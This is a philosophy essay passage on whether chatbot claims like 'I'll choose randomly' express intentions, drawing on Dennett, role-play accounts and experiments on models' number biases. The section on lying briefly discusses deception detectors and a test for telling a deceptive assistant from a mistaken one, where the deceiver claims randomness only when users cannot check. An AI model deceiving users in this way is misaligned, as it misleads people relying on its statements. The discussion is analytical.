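Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose thinking of a chat assistant as playing a part. The software puts a hidden preamble describing a helpful assistant before the conversation, and the network continues the text as someone who fits that description might. On this account, "I'll choose randomly" suits the part because an obliging person would say it when asked for a number.

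Shanahan and colleagues think the model is more like a performer in improvised theater than an actor who knows the part beforehand, because it keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing the game picks an object at the start and sticks to it. The chat assistant gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and names an object only when the player gives up. If the player regenerates that last reply, the assistant will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. (In a game with the numbers 1 to 10, GPT-4o would probably name 7 on nearly every rerun, so it would seem to have picked a number at the start.) *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a web version of the game for students and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's variant, in which the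 object takes shape through the questions.

The character has whatever states the text gives it. If the reply is just "I'll choose randomly: 7", the text contains an intention and an answer with nothing to connect them. With a longer reply, a reader can check whether the answer follows from the written procedure. GPT-4o's written procedure guided its answer on the 70/30 split, but on the even choice from 1 to 5, its answer usually didn't match the number it had made up.

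The character does best on correction, provided it can see its earlier choices. When the prompt included all its earlier digits, Gemini-2.5-Pro kept its digit counts reasonably even.

Independent calls keep no record of earlier answers, and it isn't clear that a single character is answering them all. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to one conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is one cart even though many machines around the world keep it going. If Chalmers is right, 200 independent calls involve 200 speakers who each say 7 once, so no speaker has a lopsided record. The lopsided odds behind their answers belong to the network.

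A character can also claim to use suitable means. In a novel, a character who says she rolled a die has rolled one, because the author has made it so. When Qwen3-8B suggested a 100-sided die and then offered 42, no die was used to produce the 42. A character can therefore intend a random choice in the way that Hamlet intends revenge, but a raffle organizer can't infer the odds from that intention.

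Shanahan and colleagues don't think role play makes the consequences harmless. They point out that it's little comfort to someone tricked into sending real money that the assistant was only playing a role. They also limit their account to base models and say it's unclear how well it applies after fine-tuning, which may blur the distinction between the character and the model that produces it. The models that answer 7 almost every time are fine-tuned, so the account may not fit them.

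### The whole system

The whole system is the only candidate that can contain a real source of randomness. The decoder makes real random draws, and a tool can run an ordinary random number generator. The written plan guides the answer if the network writes a program, the sandbox runs it, and the reply reports the result. Such a system can also be sensitive to the odds. With the string-seed prompt, DeepSeek-R1 followed a 30/70 split about as closely as ordinary software did.

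The correction test is harder to score. Gu and colleagues, not the Gemini models, noticed that the sandbox was giving repeated results and wrote the instruction that fixed them, and Misaki and Akiba came up with the string seed. A system that uses a generator on instruction is like a child who rolls a die because a parent said to. According to Irregular, coding agents sometimes write a password themselves when they could have called a proper generator.

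The Gemini models deserve some credit. Gu and colleagues told them that they could use code for sampling, and the models wrote a sampling program on call after call. A system would pass all four tests if, when asked only for a fair choice, it ran a generator, noticed the repeated results and repaired the seed.

Software can also keep an aim in place over time, as a plan does for a person. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. One of them started with a description that included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. A raffle system could similarly keep "choose the winner fairly" in its instructions, so the goal would still be there when it called the random number generator. "I'll choose randomly" is most plausible as a statement of intention when it comes from a system like this, and least plausible when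 the answer is simply the next token.

### Predicting answers from an aim

The four tests look for what produces an answer. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires only that you treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and aims, work out what such an agent would do, and check whether the system does it. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Dennett's 1981 claim that a system whose behavior is predicted well this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

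Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares this with two other ways of predicting things. The physical stance uses the laws of nature, and the design stance uses knowledge of how something is built to work. He imagines a vast grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, arranged so that the grid plays chess. You could predict its next move by calculating the state of trillions of cells, or by asking what a player who wants checkmate would do. The second method is much faster but occasionally wrong.

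Dennett says a pattern in some data is real if there is a shorter way to describe the data than listing it item by item. GPT-4o's answers to the request for a number from 1 to 10 easily meet this standard. Listing 200 answers with ten possibilities each takes about 664 bits, while "7, with these exceptions" takes about 60. If GPT-4o had chosen evenly, there would usually have been no shorter description than the list, since a random series can't be compressed. An intention to choose evenly is unusual because the better someone carries it out, the less anyone can predict the next answer. Only the shares over many answers and the choice of method stay predictable.

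Here is how two possible aims do as predictions:

| Request | If it aims at equal odds | If it aims at an answer that looks random | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 7 in 10% of calls | 7 much more often than that | GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of calls |
| 1 to 30 | 1 and 30 as often as other numbers | 1 and 30 rarely | Tuned models almost never gave either |
| 1 to 100, without 42 | every other number in about 1% of calls | another number with no obvious reason behind it, such as 37 | GPT-4o answered 37 in 52% of calls |

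Dennett suggests thinking of predictions as bets. A bookmaker who believed that GPT-4o tries to give every number from 1 to 10 an equal chance, and succeeds, would offer nine to one on each. Someone who bet a dollar on 7 in each of the 200 calls would make a profit of $1,740.

The aim to look random also explains several things that seem to have little in common, including the 7s, the switch to 37, passwords with no repeated characters, and coin sequences that alternate too often. This bears on the objection that Dennett's stance is too permissive because a thermostat could count as wanting the room warm. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of aims is legitimate only when it ties together episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. "It aims to look random" meets that condition better than most aims anyone could attribute to a thermostat.

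### Looking random or continuing text

A simpler account is that the network continues text in the way its training shaped it to. It could have picked up people's habits from their text, with no aim of its own. This explains the same episodes, and both accounts would have predicted 7.

The two accounts differ in how well they explain the effect of details that have no bearing on how random an answer looks. An empty reasoning block in the prompt made Qwen3-4B much more likely to answer 17, and someone trying to look random would have no reason to care about that block. The plain account allows for the change because the block is part of the network's input, but it couldn't have predicted whether the probability would rise or fall.

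The models' favorite answers are also evidence against an aim to look random. In Ansari's 15 pairs, the tuned model's top answer from 1 to 30 was 14 in three cases and 15 in three others. Psotka and Kubovy's rules for seeming spontaneous exclude 14 because it is even, and 15 because it is a multiple of 3 and next to the middle of the range. The tuned Gemma-3-1b gives 15 a probability of 99.7 percent. An aim to look random also wouldn't explain why GPT-4o said heads 85 percent of the time, since heads looks no more random than tails. A habit picked up from people, who also tend to start with heads, would explain it.

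Telling a model that everybody says 7 wouldn't show which account is right, even if the model then switched to another number. A person who wants to look random should switch, but a network trained on what such people write might do so too. Jang and colleagues ran a similar test by showing GPT-4o how often it had answered 3, but we can't tell from their scores whether 3 was still its most common answer afterward.

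Dennett would accept both descriptions. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the same series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes few. Both get rich, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. "It aims to look random" is like Jones's pattern. Ansari's calculation from the weights is like Brown's, more accurate but more laborious.

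Dennett also thinks that two interpretations of one person could disagree about important cases with no deeper fact making either one correct. I don't think we need to accept as much indeterminacy for models, because researchers can change the formatting or the weights and see which account still works. So far the plain account fits more of the results, and assuming that the model aims to look random is a useful rule of thumb for guessing its answer.

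### Philosophers who say yes and philosophers who say no

On a view like Dennett's, a system can have intentions without consciousness or even much intelligence. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress this point in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They start from the idea that a language model is like a library, which only passes on what people have written. They object that models can use new names for new things. No earlier author could have given such a name its reference, so perhaps the model's own beliefs, desires and intentions do. The argument doesn't help much with "I'll choose randomly", because people have written that sentence many times and a library could easily contain it.

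In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation. GPT-4o's results on stated odds are a good reason to examine representations and dispositions separately. It can write down a 70/30 split correctly, which suggests that something in it represents the split, but it is not disposed to answer B 30 percent of the time.

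Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen suggest that very little intention might be needed, perhaps only a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention isn't enough, since it often takes a more specific one to settle which of two things an ambiguous word means. In the raffle, for example, "random" could mean with equal odds or merely for no particular reason, and on their view nothing in a language model could make it mean one rather than the other.

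Some writers separate the question of whether a model's words have meaning from whether the model intends anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about things in the world because the model produces them through a mapping between its internal states and those things. The paper finds no strong evidence of genuine agency and notes that, even if Grindrod is right, it doesn't follow that the model does the mapping intentionally. The words "equal odds" could then refer to equal odds even though nobody intended to produce any.

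*AI and World Models* (2026) is harsher, calling it a false assumption that language models have mental states like a person's. This is a fair warning to users who take a model's "I" at face value. It isn't quite an objection to Dennett, who asks whether treating the system as an agent predicts what it does. When a model is asked to choose with equal odds, treating it as an agent mostly doesn't predict its choices.

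Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by speaking of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behavior fits them, whatever else is true of it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, would then quasi-desire to know more about the people it talked to. He feels that the difference between ELIZA and a language model is more than one of degree, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs and desires. The objection has less force here because, when GPT-4o answers directly, it doesn't act as if it aimed at equal odds, and so lacks even a quasi-intention to produce them.

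### A lie, a mistake or just a line

To lie, a speaker normally has to say something she believes is false. For "I'll choose randomly" to be a lie, the model would normally have to believe that its answer will nearly always be 7. Models are poor at predicting their own behavior, so there is little reason to think they believe this. More generally, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model's beliefs shift easily with the context and that a model may treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Both make it hard to say what the model believed when it wrote the sentence.

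Shanahan and colleagues say that a dialogue agent can't literally lie or make an honest mistake, since it has no beliefs or intentions. It can still play a character who does either, and they suggest ways to tell which. If the model is playing an honest character whose information is wrong, its claim should stay much the same on every rerun. Their example is a model trained before the 2022 World Cup that keeps naming France as the champions. A deceptive character may also repeat itself, but what it says should change with what the listener knows. For example, a crooked car dealer lies about a car's age only to a buyer who doesn't know it.

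The same test could work for random choices. An assistant playing a deceiver would claim to choose randomly when the user couldn't check, and admit to its habits when the user had seen the counts. An assistant playing an honest but mistaken person would claim to choose randomly in both cases. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) offers a hint in favor of the honest version. It reports tests of how language models interpret a speaker called Robin, and the results best fit the rule that Robin asserts only what she believes. If a model writes its own character's lines by the same rule, the character believes that it will choose randomly, as the colleague does. But the tests were about Robin, and a model may treat its own character differently.

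A chatbot that says "I'll choose randomly" may not be asserting anything. Schlangen (2025) argues that only persons can assert, and that chatbots aren't persons, so they produce only "loose talk". In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz take a similar view of a chatbot that says sorry. They argue that it produces the form of an apology because people do, and they classify the result as bullshit, which in philosophy means speech produced without concern for whether it is true. "I'll choose randomly" fits that description rather well.

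*Chatting with Bots* (2024) considers the cases for and against chatbot assertion and settles on an intermediate category, "proto-assertion". *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) accepts the term "quasi-assertion" for the output but argues that the label alone doesn't show that people learn from it differently than from human assertion. An airport loudspeaker announcement can tell travelers the same thing whether an employee or a computer makes it. This defense of learning from machine output works when the output is reliable, but someone who takes a model's "I'll choose randomly" as information about the odds will usually end up with a false belief, whatever we call the sentence.

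If a chatbot doesn't itself make claims, the people who deployed it may be making them through it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) consider cases where an AI system generates assertions on behalf of human beings. If a shop's chatbot tells customers that it will choose a prize winner at random, the shop has arguably told them so. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, doubts that treating chatbots as proxies accounts for all the responsibility, because a speaker's commitments are to the particular person she is speaking to. He thinks responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself, so either chatbots don't really speak or we have to broaden what we mean by responsibility.

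The right description therefore depends on the speaker. The network computes its odds, which is not the same as making a claim about them. If the character makes a claim at all, it makes an honest mistake. If a system runs a working random number generator, "I'll choose randomly" is true, and the shop can vouch for it.

### Whether the failure spreads to other intentions

Failing to choose evenly isn't enough to show that language models have no intentions, since people fail at it too and nobody concludes that people have none. The failure is also quite specific. When Jang and colleagues asked for 5 every time, or ruled out 2, 3 and 4, GPT-4o complied. If we treat it as an agent that tries to do what the prompt asks, we can predict these results, and we go wrong only when the prompt asks for a spread of answers. An even spread is an odd thing to ask of a single reply, because only a set of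 replies can be evenly spread.

Someone could still say that GPT-4o intends equal odds but can't produce them unaided, like a colleague who chooses in his head and doesn't know that he favors 7. Dennett allows an interpreter to dismiss some failures as noise, but warns against saving an interpretation with more and more far-fetched excuses. This explanation isn't far-fetched, because it predicts that the system will use a generator when it has one, as the Gemini models did in the sandbox. An agent that only wanted to look random could have answered 7 without writing a program. The evidence would be stronger if the prompt hadn't mentioned that code could be used for sampling.

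Arguments like Hattiangadi and Schoubye's don't depend on any of this. They would apply just as much to a model that chose perfectly evenly.
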